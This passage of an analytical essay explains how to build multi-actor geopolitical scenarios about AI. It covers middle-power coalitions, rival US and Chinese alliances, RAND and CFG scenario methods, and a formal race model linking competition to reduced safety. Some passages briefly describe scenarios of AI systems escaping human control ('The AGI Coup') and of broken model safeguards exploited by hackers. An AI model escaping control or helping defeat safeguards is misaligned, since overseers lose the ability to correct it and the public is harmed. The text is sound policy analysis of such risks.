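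Sharing works for countries that face the same threats, trust one another and can enforce joint decisions. Hedging, or combining suppliers from several countries, needs skilled staff who can make the suppliers' systems work together. It suits Japan and Singapore better than a country at risk of invasion, and it can make every supplier suspicious.

An analyst can check a scenario against these conditions. If a poor country with few engineers hedges successfully among five suppliers, or a badly threatened country defies its protector, the writer needs to explain how.

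Brookings combines the routes in what it calls "modular sovereignty". Countries would share the parts that need scale, such as large training runs, and keep control of how they use the results. This approach would concentrate on hospitals, power grids, railways and other systems where the operator's nationality matters more than the price. ECFR proposes an EU-led club whose members would get time on Europe's planned supercomputers in return for money and access to their own. The club would begin with development and leave regulation for later, because many potential members have little interest in common rules.

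Money is less of an obstacle if governments are customers. On 30 July 2026, the European Commission opened a tender for up to seven "gigafactories", with up to €10 billion of public funding. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works every year, according to Brookings. Committing 1 percent of that to shared AI projects would provide €20 billion a year, twice the maximum public funding in the tender. Companies could also borrow against the orders.

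Brookings compares two European precedents, Airbus and Gaia-X. Airbus had a company responsible for delivery and airlines that placed binding orders. Gaia-X, a project to link European data and cloud services, had working groups and standards but little capital and no product that any one party had to deliver. Only a coalition organized like Airbus would have the budget and authority to count as a single actor in a scenario.

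Even then, it might come too late for a scenario ending in 2029. Brookings expects Europe's first gigafactories around the middle of 2028. Noetra plans a general model around fiscal year 2028 and one designed for robots around 2030. So a club founded in 2027 would depend on American suppliers for at least its first year and have its own capacity for perhaps the scenario's last eighteen months. That may help a hospital keep running through a cut-off in 2029, but it would not change who leads the race.

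The threat to switch suppliers has a similar weakness. *Digital swing states*, in the Hindustan Times, suggests that India, France and Japan could together threaten to move to open-weight models or European processor designs. The models are available now, but a new processor design still needs a factory, and the most advanced ones are usually made by TSMC.

None of these routes is best everywhere, and Winter-Levy and his co-authors make their advice depend on the scenario.

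### Do these countries want the same things?

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called on middle powers to act together in a speech at Davos in January 2026. Hindustan Times' *This moment in history & role of middle powers* doubts that such a diverse group has common interests. Nine months after the speech, Hindustan Times' *How to survive a predatory world order* found the response patchy. Brazil, India and South Africa did not see why Canada should lead, and many countries in the global south do not share its regret over the loss of the old order.

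Gideon Rachman objects in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. Anton Leicht makes a similar argument about AI in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, pointing out that middle powers don't control compute, model weights or access to advanced systems. Their best strategy therefore depends on what the superpowers want. If Washington and Beijing treat AI as a weapon, a middle power needs a patron and must prove that it can keep secrets. If they treat it like oil, the country mainly needs something to sell. If Washington guards its models while Beijing gives its own away, the country has to choose between expensive access to frontier models and cheap access to less advanced ones.

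Leicht adds in *The Awareness Gap* that many of these governments do not realise how fast AI is advancing. An analyst should account for this when writing the governments' decisions, because well-informed players may discover a clever coalition in an afternoon that real cabinets would not consider until 2030.

Analysts can use the dependence table to test the claim about common interests one item at a time. Britain, Japan and South Korea all depend on the same American closed models, so all three would gain from guaranteed access. But the UAE and France both want more American processors, and supply is short, so sales to one may leave fewer for the other. High memory prices benefit South Korea but not India, which buys memory. Countries that would disagree about chips could therefore plausibly form a coalition on access to models.

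Narrow coalitions sometimes hold. When President Trump threatened to take Greenland, European governments supported Denmark and prepared trade measures, and he settled for a security pact. A sharp fall in the markets helped, so the episode is only partial evidence that unity works. The dispute was also over territory, and Europeans agreed about what they were defending, whereas the treaty against superintelligence would need them to agree about a danger that many ministers do not yet believe in.

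### Pax Silica and its Chinese rival

While analysts were designing coalitions of middle powers, the United States and China were recruiting the same countries. Pax Silica, the American-led initiative, aims to secure the supply chains for AI, from minerals and chips to data centres. The World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) is its Chinese-led counterpart, and the two overlap very little.

| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
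|---|---|---|
| Launched | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Members | 24 by June 2026, including Japan, South Korea and the EU | 29 founders, including Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan |
| Attraction for members | Technology partnerships, factories, a place in American supply chains | A voice in AI standards, closer ties to a supplier of cheap open systems |
| Stated terms | Joint protection of sensitive technology; no substantive role in a competing initiative | Open and inclusive, according to Beijing |

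Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel signed Pax Silica's founding declaration with the United States. The State Department said at the time that it did not aim to isolate any country. The EU joined in late June 2026, after initial opposition from France. Beijing presents WAICO as a way to stop the major countries from owning AI. IANS's *Pax Silica and WAICO may herald new era of bloc politics* (2026) notes that Washington and Beijing both call their projects "positive-sum" and warns that the projects could still divide the digital world in two.

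Washington's terms have become stricter. *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026) reports that in June, Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of Pax Silica, was still stressing its flexibility. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI in June, a wider group than Pax Silica. The draft told them that Pax Silica was a commitment and that they could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own".

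*Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) treats the draft as a warning not to join China's organisation. But as Brookings points out, the draft never names China, and its wording is broad enough to cover a purely middle-power project, such as those Brookings and ECFR propose. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the draft. Fortune's *Everyone is hedging* (2026) reports that by October the department was saying openly that countries could not be trusted partners while "substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision. What counts as substantive is still open to argument.

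This policy threatens a central part of Forethought's plan, because a middle power cannot easily keep China as a credible alternative if signing up with the United States means giving up its Chinese ties. The scenario analyst has to decide whether Washington enforces the rule, and against whom. Expelling a small member would do little harm, but expelling South Korea would endanger the supply of memory chips that Pax Silica exists to protect.

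On 15 November the United States signed a further agreement, the San Francisco Declaration, with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. The signatories promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology and to protect ports, energy and computer networks. The text published in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) calls for working groups, with five proposed so far. China's foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive groupings.

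A declaration with working groups is closer to Gaia-X than to Airbus, by Brookings' comparison, but funding could change that. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), a 3 December report from a little-known outlet, mentions a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to check cargo in Panama, but says it is unclear how the participants would finance and monitor them.

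India, whose population the rich democracies would need, has now joined an American-led effort to build up AI supply chains, as have Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia. This hurts the prospects of the treaty against superintelligence. These countries could in principle sign the treaty too, but it would require them to stop supplying the United States with the AI hardware they have just promised to help it protect.

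### Kazakhstan and the swing states

Kazakhstan belongs to both groupings. Its AI minister joined Pax Silica in Washington in June and went to Shanghai three weeks later to make the country a founding member of WAICO. It has critical minerals and cheap electricity, and both sides offer it something for them. The government has signed a deal worth up to $10 billion, involving Nvidia, for a cluster of data centres. Chinese direct investment reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025, according to local officials. (The first figure is a ceiling for a whole project and the second is one year's investment, so they do not show which partner is worth more.)

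Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told the Associated Press that her country was in a "very precarious spot" and did not want a binary choice. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks the competition gives such "swing countries" power, particularly because Beijing has to court them, while Washington already has a network of allies.

A swing state is a country that both groupings court. It need not be large or occupy a middle position. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) applies the term to South Korea, Singapore and India, which can delay committing, align on only some issues, or mediate between competing sets of rules. All three have since signed the San Francisco Declaration, which probably makes mediation harder but does not stop them from buying Chinese models.

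In the example scenario, a swing state can affect which countries use whose models. Kazakhstan, with 21 million people, is too small to matter much on its own, so the analyst could give several hedging countries a single role if they would respond to pressure in the same way. A dated event can then force them to choose a side. Suppose that in March 2027 Washington tells every member of Pax Silica to leave WAICO within six months or lose its processor licences. A country with a half-built Nvidia data centre would probably leave WAICO. One that has not yet received any chips has less to lose and might wait to see what Beijing offers.

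## Building a set of scenarios around more than two actors

Suppose each actor in a scenario can cooperate, wait or compete. Two actors then have 3², or 9, possible combinations of postures, and six have 3⁶, or 729. The eight state actors in the example scenario have 6,561, and adding OpenAI and Anthropic raises the total to 59,049.

Those figures assume that an actor behaves the same way towards everyone, which few do. The Netherlands, for example, lets ASML sell its best machines to TSMC but not to Chinese factories. Six actors form 15 pairs, so if each pair can be friendly, neutral or hostile, there are 3¹⁵ possibilities, or about 14 million, compared with 3 for two actors. If each of the six instead has a single posture towards everyone but can change it once, halfway through, the 729 starting combinations become 729 × 729, or 531,441, paths.

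A minister might read five scenarios, so the analyst has to drop nearly all the possible combinations without losing one that would have changed the minister's mind. Analysts have done this by crossing only two variables, by listing combinations and removing the ones that make no sense, or by working back from the assumptions a plan depends on.

### Crossing two variables

A scenario grid keeps the number of scenarios small by leaving out the actors' postures. In their Carnegie study, Winter-Levy and his co-authors cross the speed of frontier progress with the frontier premium, the lead of the best systems over open or cheap ones. Progress is fast or slow and the premium is large or small, so there are four worlds regardless of the number of countries. The study then offers advice that depends on whether a country has a place in the AI supply chain or mainly feels the effects of what others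 build. Advice for six countries in four worlds comes to 24 entries, which are much easier to read than 729 scenarios.

Fast progress and a large premium lead to what they call Chokepoint World. One company, or a small group of companies, builds systems that others cannot easily copy. More compute keeps producing large gains, developers learn to block distillation and protect their research secrets, and the United States keeps its lead in chips partly by enforcing export controls. The gap between American and Chinese systems widens quickly. Companies then build models with cyber and military abilities far beyond those of Mythos, and American security agencies press for tighter limits on who may use them. Allied governments may lobby for some access, particularly for their own agencies, but the public largely loses access to the strongest models, under restrictions much tighter than those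 of June 2026.

The United States gains most in this world. Winter-Levy and his co-authors think the best option for some middle powers may be a position in the supply chain that they can trade for continued access. Others might look for a different kind of interdependence that would make Washington reluctant to cut them off.

The other three worlds are called Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage, and their names suggest where each belongs in the grid. The table shows what the four combinations would mean for South Korea, which makes memory chips, and Britain, which mostly buys models. Except for the general advice for Chokepoint World, the entries are inferences from the two variables and the dependence table.

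| World | Progress and premium | Who gains | South Korea's best move | Britain's best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast, large | The United States, and suppliers it cannot replace | Trade memory for guaranteed access | Become useful enough that a cut-off would hurt Washington |
| Tiered Access | Slow, large | Countries in the top tier | Bargain early, before buyers find other memory | Secure a long contract and keep an open-weight model as backup |
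| Transform or Die | Fast, small | Countries that reorganise quickly | Put AI into factories and strengthen cyber defences | Put AI into public services and strengthen cyber defences |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow, small | Countries that use AI well, and sellers of cheap models | Sell memory to everyone | Buy the cheapest adequate model and train staff |

South Korea's memory chips give it less power over access in the bottom two rows, because anyone can get a nearly equivalent model elsewhere. Britain's position improves there for the same reason. In Transform or Die, though, hackers can get the same models, and hospitals have little time to prepare.

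Some advice holds in most of the grid. Winter-Levy and his co-authors find that leverage at a chokepoint is valuable in almost every technological future, and most so where AI threatens middle powers most. Where the right choice is unclear, they advise governments to keep their options open, gather information and hedge against the most dangerous futures, although countries that wait for complete clarity may act too late. The advice about chokepoints is more useful to Seoul than to London, because a country that starts looking for a chokepoint in 2027 is unlikely to have one before the example scenario ends in 2029.

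The four worlds are probably not equally likely. Winter-Levy and his co-authors point out that heavy use of compute could produce both fast progress and a large lead. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and the premium is large 70 percent of the time when progress is fast but only 30 percent of the time when it is slow. Chokepoint World and Adopt for Advantage would then have a 35 percent chance each, and the other two 15 percent each. An analyst with time for only two worlds would write the two likelier ones. Conditions can also shift from one world to another, so the advice for 2027 may be wrong by 2029.

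A grid's variables can obscure the choices actors make. The frontier premium, for example, depends on decisions as well as technology. In Chokepoint World, it stays large partly because developers block distillation and Washington enforces export controls, and the controls on chipmaking machines depend on Dutch and Japanese cooperation. If the Dutch government let ASML service more machines in China, the premium might shrink, but the grid wouldn't show who caused the change. The analyst can list beside each variable the decisions that could move it and who makes them.

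### Listing combinations and striking them out

Morphological analysis allows many more variables. Analysts list the factors that might matter, give each a few possible values, write out all the combinations, and discard any that are inconsistent or uninformative. CFG chose this method for its scenarios of advanced AI because it wanted more than two axes.

The team started with 25 factors and kept nine. Each factor had to be able to change an important decision, such as where billions in AI investment go. It also had to be as independent of the others as possible. The team dropped factors that mattered mainly as causes of something else on the list, which it called upstream, and factors that were mostly consequences, which it called downstream. The nine that remained are yes-or-no questions:

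- Can AI agents reliably do routine office tasks of more than five steps?
- Can AI make AI research at least three times faster?
- Do the safeguards in closed models prevent large-scale misuse?
- Is there a method for keeping AI systems to their developers' goals even when people can no longer judge the systems' work?
- Is the leading American developer less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one?
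- Is any single developer at least a year ahead of its competitors?
- Can anyone download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations?
- Have the American and Chinese governments both launched big projects to beat the other to a decisive strategic advantage?
- Have at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, agreed to binding limits on developing advanced AI?

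Nine such questions have 2⁹, or 512, sets of answers. Countries other than the two rivals hardly appear in them, and the EU comes up once, as a necessary party to an agreement. The longer list included a Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan and an end to shortages of AI chips, but CFG dropped both as upstream. That filter is risky for a scenario with more actors, because suppliers' decisions nearly always come upstream of the question of who leads in AI, so it tends to remove the suppliers.

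CFG then looked for pairs and triplets of answers to discard, and published four rules. One removes cases in which AI doesn't speed up AI research and there is no reliable method for keeping it to its developers' goals, because CFG considers such a method less important when systems are less capable. The other three have more effect on which countries can matter.

CFG ruled out an arms race in a world where AI does not greatly speed up AI research, because it assumed that governments would not treat AI as an urgent security matter without that speedup. This assumption is debatable, because governments often fund a technology based on what they expect it to do, and Sullivan and Feldman's matrix includes two worlds in which China races even though AI stays bounded.

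The rule about leads removes even more than it appears to. Unless there is a multilateral agreement, CFG excludes worlds where one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors and the American lead over China is narrow. If the front-runner is American, the two answers do contradict each other. But a French developer could be a year ahead of both rivals while they remained close to each other. A Chinese developer could also be far ahead, since an American developer that is behind is, by definition, less than a year ahead. Taken literally, the rule removes every Chinese front-runner unless a treaty exists. It also removes a French one, unless the leading American developer is at least a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. (CFG's explanation of the rule describes a narrow American lead as one of at least a year, which reverses its own definition.)

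CFG also left out scenarios in which powerful open-weight models do not lead to large-scale misuse. It did so because it considered the misuse cases more relevant to policy and wanted to limit the number of scenarios, not because it thought the combination unlikely. For a ministry in Seoul that fears losing access to American models, though, capable and reasonably safe open-weight models may be the most useful case to study. The formula printed beside the exclusion rule mistakenly excludes the cases with large-scale misuse, so anyone who applied it mechanically would discard the scenarios CFG wanted to keep.

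The four rules reduce the total to 210 combinations, which is still far too many to write up. The rules about AI research, goals and the arms race leave 5 of the 8 combinations of those three answers. The rule about leads leaves 7 of 8, and the rule about open weights leaves 3 of 4. The question about office tasks is unrestricted and keeps both its answers, so the total is 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210.

CFG used judgement to narrow the remaining combinations. It grouped similar ones into clusters and asked whether changing one answer inside a cluster changed its implications or only a detail. The team expected about ten to be a good number, so that readers would not be overwhelmed. It acknowledges that people differ over what is plausible or relevant, and it used internal debate and a group of outside experts to challenge its choices. These precautions are sensible, but they do not make the exclusions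 objective, and a team in Jakarta with the same 512 combinations might well have kept different ones.

### Europe and the companies in CFG's scenarios

The finished set, CFG's *The future of AI*, has five scenarios with two endings each, ranging from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion. It organises them by whether automated research drives rapid growth or progress levels off, and by whether one actor dominates or several compete. This reduces the long list of factors to something close to a grid, although the stories also draw on other factors.

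Europe does best in the Plateau scenario, where developers run short of good data and bigger training runs improve models less and less. Several European countries announce projects worth billions, often with private money from the Middle East, and one member state's leading company almost matches the American and Chinese leaders by the end of 2025. By 2027 attention has moved from frontier models to small ones that run on phones and laptops and suit particular languages and communities.

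The endings diverge in mid-2027, when the fictional company FrontierAI finishes a training run with five times more compute than any earlier public model. In one ending, the result disappoints, investment collapses, and cheap AI spreads slowly enough for most people to adapt. In the other, it succeeds, and four months later a company called OmniAI announces an open-weight model that is about as good, with new safeguards against harmful modification. A research group breaks the safeguards in December 2027, and hackers use altered models to attack shops, transport networks and local governments. The EU had seen little reason to restrict open weights, which public services relied on to keep data private, but it now turns its cybersecurity agency into a cross-border police force with emergency powers.

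Companies make most of the decisions in this story. OmniAI's managers choose to release the model but withhold the software that turns it into a reliable agent, and the staff argue about it. The EU has one important choice, whether to restrict open weights before anything goes wrong. The member state with the strong company is unnamed and has no policy on who may use the company's models. The two endings differ in whether FrontierAI's training run succeeds, which no actor decides.

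In Big AI, internal divisions stall Europe and a hardware shortage holds China back. A few companies sell capable AI agents, and deepfake crises in 2027 push the United States towards restricting open models. In one ending, tireless digital workers drive growth. In the other, called "silicon blackmail", the companies control AI so completely that even governments cannot challenge them. CFG warns that concentrated control of models, chips and data centres would threaten the EU's sovereignty in particular.

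A third cluster in CFG's method covers conflict between the United States and China. It requires automated AI research, a marginal American lead and no international treaty, and its definition does not mention Europe. Europe's importance in these scenarios thus depends heavily on the pace of technology, and an analyst in Brussels would want at least one scenario in which a European decision changes the outcome of a fast race.

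### A table of decisions for six governments

The analyst can give other countries a larger role by using decisions as the variables. The example scenario has more than six actors, but six are enough to show the method.

| Actor | Possible decisions |
|---|---|
| United States | Sell the best models widely; limit them to chosen partners; keep them at home |
| China | Let developers publish weights at once; after a delay; not at all |
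| Netherlands | Loosen controls on lithography; keep them; tighten them |
| South Korea | Sell memory freely; demand access to models in return; cut sales to American buyers |
| United Arab Emirates | Host only American customers; host both sides; switch to Chinese processors |
| European Union | Apply its present rules; relax them; restrict American models |

These decisions can be combined in 729 ways, but three rules eliminate some of the combinations. The EU cannot restrict American models that never leave the United States. South Korea has no reason to demand access or cut sales if Washington already sells its best models widely. If Washington is strict enough to keep those models at home, it would also stop the Netherlands from loosening its controls.

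If the United States sells the models widely, South Korea has one sensible option and the Netherlands and the EU have three each, which makes 9 combinations. If the United States limits sales to partners, all three have three options, which makes 27. If it keeps the models at home, South Korea has three options and the other two have two each, which makes 12. Multiplying the total of 48 by the 9 combinations of Chinese and Emirati decisions gives 432 combinations.

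The rule about the EU follows from logic, but the one about the Netherlands is a guess about power. A Dutch government that had just lost access to American models might have more reason to defy Washington. Dropping the Dutch rule restores 54 combinations, including some in which a supplier retaliates, and those may be the most interesting in the table. The analyst should therefore note whether each rule rests on a contradiction, a judgement about motives or a decision to save space, because a reader can challenge the last two.

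If the analyst fixes the Chinese and Emirati decisions at their most likely values, 48 combinations remain. The analyst can sort these by how they affect the scenario's three outcomes: the gap between the rivals' best models, other countries' access to models, and the chance of an attack. If two combinations lead to the same results, the analyst can drop one.

### Working back from assumptions

A government that already has a plan can use assumption-based planning, which James Dewar and three colleagues at RAND described in 1993, to find what could ruin it. Planners start with what has to be true for the plan to work, look for the assumptions most likely to fail, and choose signposts, which are events that would show an assumption starting to fail.

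*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, draws on this method. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The team reviewed existing work, drafted scenarios, and then tested and revised them through 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, including former policymakers. They chose scenarios for their potential impact rather than their likelihood.

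The eight scenarios form a grid. One axis is who gains, and the other is whether a single actor leads AGI development or several race closely. Interviewees regularly named the second axis as important, and American policy can influence it. Expensive compute and strict export controls leave few developers, while a cheap breakthrough or stolen weights could leave many.

| Scenario | Development | Result | Who leads |
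|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Several actors | The United States gains | The United States, with its allies |
| Cold War 2 | Several actors | American adversaries gain | The United States and China, roughly equal |
| The Wild Frontier | Several actors | Both lose power | Many states, companies and other groups |
| The Corked Bottle | Several actors | Development halts | The United States and China, under a treaty |
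| The New '90s | One actor | The United States gains | The US government and American companies |
| Authoritarian Advantage | One actor | China gains | China |
| The AGI Coup | One actor | Both lose power | AI systems outside human control |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | One actor | Development halts | The United States, until China responds with force |

This grid crosses a cause with a result, whereas most grids cross two causes. The writer has to work out what would make the result follow from the cause, so each scenario includes a list of key assumptions.

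"Cold War 2" counts as decentralised development, although only two countries lead it. AGI remains so expensive that only large companies and states can build it, and the United States and China crowd out the rest. Each tries to lock other countries into its own systems. Pavel and colleagues class the result as a gain for US adversaries because the United States, though not behind, no longer has a clear economic and military edge. The scenario differs from the two-rival baseline only in its technology.

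In "The New '90s", American companies lead, in an unusually close partnership with their government. AI helps attackers more than defenders, so the government takes direct control of AI development. Everyone else is more than a year behind in creating AGI and years behind in using it, and Washington decides who gets access. The scenario assumes the United States depends much less on the rest of the world than in the other scenarios. That would be a large change, given how much American companies rely on TSMC.

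"The Corked Bottle" begins with an AI accident, such as serious damage to critical infrastructure. Governments sign a treaty that restricts AGI development and allows international monitoring of data centres. The United States and China are again the main actors. Both sign the treaty, then cheat by continuing development it was meant to stop, and patchy verification leaves each suspicious of the other. The scenario gives no third country the job of inspecting the data centres, although some organisation has to do it.

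In all three scenarios the leaders are the United States, China or both, but third countries can still matter through the assumptions. Pavel and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations, so the last two columns of this table apply the method to the example scenario.

| Scenario | Assumption | Who could break it | Signpost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold War 2 | AGI stays too expensive for anyone else | A French or South Korean developer with a much cheaper method | A third-country model equals the leaders' with a tenth of their compute |
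| The New '90s | The United States can do without foreign suppliers | Taiwan, South Korea or the Netherlands | American data centres still need foreign processors and memory in 2028 |
| The Corked Bottle | Inspections remain patchy | Britain, if both sides trust its inspectors | Both rivals let the same inspectors into a data centre |

Third countries have a much larger role in "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads". Developers in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all build AGI, and European and American regulators agree on common rules. Pavel and colleagues write that the United States cannot deny its adversaries the chips they need without allied help, because it does not control the supply chain alone. They add that disputes among the allies could make the scenario unworkable. A planner could write a separate scenario in which one ally refuses to cooperate.

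The assumptions behind a set of scenarios can change quickly. In November 2023, Pavel, Ke and colleagues wrote in *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* that AI had no obvious inputs that governments could control and that computing power was widely available. In July 2025, RAND's newsletter *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* announced a study with eight new scenarios. The study, which shared four authors with the 2023 paper, treated control of advanced chips as important in several of them. Within those twenty months, the Netherlands and Taiwan had gone from background to countries that an American planner could hardly ignore.

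The 2023 paper sorted its four scenarios by who controls AI: American companies, the US government with a few partners such as Britain, a group of Chinese organisations, or an international consortium of governments and companies. This is a quick way to build scenarios around actors, but each scenario has a single winner or group in control, so it gives little detail on how that winner or group would bargain with anyone else.

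The RAND study also considered a fifth result, in which both the United States and its adversaries gain power over the rest of the world. Pavel and colleagues did not give it a separate column because one side usually gains more, and they partly covered it under the first two results. That choice is reasonable for a reader in Washington, but the missing column may be the most important one for a reader in Ottawa or Seoul, because it describes a world in which both superpowers can dictate terms to their country.

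The choice of interviewees may have had a similar effect. Most were AI experts, and the researchers acknowledge that the scenarios may reflect a technical focus and any blind spots the experts had. A few interviews with export officials in The Hague or memory manufacturers in South Korea might have produced different assumptions.

### Choosing a method

A grid suits a government that has not yet chosen a strategy and needs to compare several quickly. It works best if two uncertainties outweigh the rest and no single country can settle either. A table of decisions is better for studying how several governments might respond to one another, but it requires people who know each country well and time to argue about the exclusions. Assumption-based planning requires an existing plan. It can show an official in London which foreign decision would undo a contract for American models, but it is less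 likely to produce a new strategy.

CFG's project ran from August 2024 to April 2025, while CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* draws on a single full-day exercise in the spring of 2025. The Canadian think tank held the exercise with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister, and participants came from government, universities and business. A day is too short to examine hundreds of combinations, but long enough for officials to say which outcomes would affect their own decisions.

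Whichever method produces the set, analysts usually write each scenario as a story, and a good story can persuade readers of more than the evidence supports. In CFG's Plateau, a chipmaker's shares jump 20 percent and hackers gain new tools after a breach in December 2027. Such details help readers imagine the events but make the whole path less likely. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the last, the complete path has only an 11 percent chance. Readers may still find the story more believable than a bare statement that open-weight models could help hackers.

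Dates at least let readers check a scenario against events. In Plateau, a European company is nearly level with the leaders by the end of 2025, and progress flattens by late 2026. But in November 2026, Mistral's best model was still far behind the leaders, whose scores had kept rising during the year. An analyst could still use Plateau, since progress may slow later, but would have to move its dates and find another reason for Europe to catch up.

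The example scenario can combine the methods. All five versions in the table start at the end of 2026 with fast progress and a large frontier premium, the conditions of Chokepoint World. Every version except the first adds one decision or agreement from outside Washington, so that readers can see its effect.

| Version | What sets it apart | Possible position in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Present rules | No third country changes its policy | Progress stays fast and the premium large |
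| Memory for models | South Korea demands guaranteed access in return for memory | The premium stays large, but South Korea keeps access |
| Dutch opening | The Netherlands lets ASML service more machines in China | Chinese compute grows and the premium starts to shrink |
| Free weights | Beijing lets developers publish their best models at once | Progress stays fast and the premium becomes small |
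| Inspected pause | After an accident, both rivals agree to a pause and admit British inspectors | Progress slows and the gap stays roughly as it was |

Russia, the UAE and the EU can respond in all five versions, but the versions are not defined by their decisions. This suits a study of chip supply and access to models. An analyst in Brussels might replace "Dutch opening" with a version in which the EU restricts American models, and one in Abu Dhabi might add a version in which the UAE switches to Chinese processors. Publishing the discarded combinations, with the reason for dropping each one, would let them make these changes without rebuilding the whole set.

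## Calculating what one more competitor or supplier changes

An analyst can use a written scenario to show the direction of the effect of another country's decision, and a calculation to show its size, if the analyst is willing to reduce governments and companies to a few numbers. Competitors and suppliers need different calculations because a competitor tries to win the race, while a supplier affects how well others can compete.

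### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race to build the first extremely powerful AI. Teams can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and its precautions determine the chance of a disaster that ruins everyone. The model uses these symbols:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, meaning how good it is at building AI.
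- *µ* is the highest possible capability. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely. When *µ* is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (no risk).
- *c* − *s* is the team's score. A team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.3 scores 0.6.
- *e* is enmity, or how much teams mind losing to one another, from 0 to 1.

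If the winner chose safety *s*, its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it given the others' choices (a Nash equilibrium). The result depends on what the teams know.

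In the **no-information** case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own, so all choose the same safety level, *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount, *h*, raises a team's chance of winning by *h*/*µ*, and winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also adds *h* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that exceeds 1, teams choose full safety.

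With **private information**, each team knows only its own capability and chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Stronger teams are more careful because they are more likely to win without taking risks.

When information is public, every team knows every capability, and only the leader's lead over the runner-up, *d*, matters. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just under *s* − *d*. Winning is then worth about *s* − *d* to the runner-up, and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. These are equal when *s* = *d*/*e*, which is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it. With complete hostility (*e* = 1), the leader's safety equals its lead.

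If hostility is complete and capabilities run from 0 to 1, the average risk of disaster in the public case is *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 67 percent for two teams, 75 percent for three and 83 percent for five. The *n* capabilities divide the range into *n* + 1 gaps of equal average length, so the average lead is 1/(*n* + 1), and the leader's average safety is the same. Armstrong and colleagues' general formula, 1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) when *µ* is no greater than *e*, gives the same figures.

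This table adds the other information conditions and a last column in which hostility is half as strong. All figures use *µ* = 1.

| Teams | No information, *e* = 1 | Private, *e* = 1 | Public, *e* = 1 | Public, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% | 42% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% | 75% | 53% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% | 67% |

These percentages do not estimate the real danger from AI. They are high partly because, at *µ* = 1, a team can gain as much by dropping all its precautions as by going from the lowest capability to the highest. The comparisons between them are more useful. A third team adds 8 percentage points to the risk in the public case, while a sixth would add only 2. Halving the hostility among three teams lowers the risk by 22 points, much more than removing one team does.

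Armstrong and colleagues conclude that adding teams increases the danger when teams know everything about capabilities, and either increases it or leaves it at zero when they know nothing. Adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and *µ* is large. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1 to 0.5 percent. If the teams could see one another's capabilities, the same change would raise it from 8 to 19 percent.

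Real AI developers are somewhere in between, because they can see one another's released models and test scores but not everything their rivals are still training.

### A third team with a known capability

An analyst deciding whether to add France learns more from fixing the capabilities and seeing where France would fit than from averaging over all possible third teams. This table assumes that information is public, hostility is complete, and a merged team keeps the higher of its members' capabilities.

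| Teams in the race | Lead | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.9, 0.6 and a third at 0.4 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.9, 0.6 and a third at 0.8 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.9 and 0.6, after the team at 0.8 joins the leader | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.9 and 0.4, after the team at 0.6 joins the leader | 0.5 | 50% |

A third team at 0.4 changes nothing because the leader only has to stay ahead of the runner-up. At 0.8, the third team becomes the runner-up and reduces the leader's margin for safety to 0.1. A newcomer could also make the race safer by getting far ahead. If the two original teams were at 0.5 and 0.4, the risk would be 90 percent, and a newcomer at 0.9 would lower it to 60 percent.

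Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, but the effect depends on which teams merge. If several middle powers at 0.4 pooled their money and reached 0.8, as supporters of a shared frontier programme might hope, the risk would rise from 70 to 90 percent. That estimate may be too high, because the model gives every pair of teams the same enmity, whereas a club of American allies would probably be less hostile to the United States than China is.

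No benchmark measures a country's capability on this scale, so the analyst should try several values to see whether the newcomer could plausibly become first or second before the scenario ends.

### Luck and the losers' accidents

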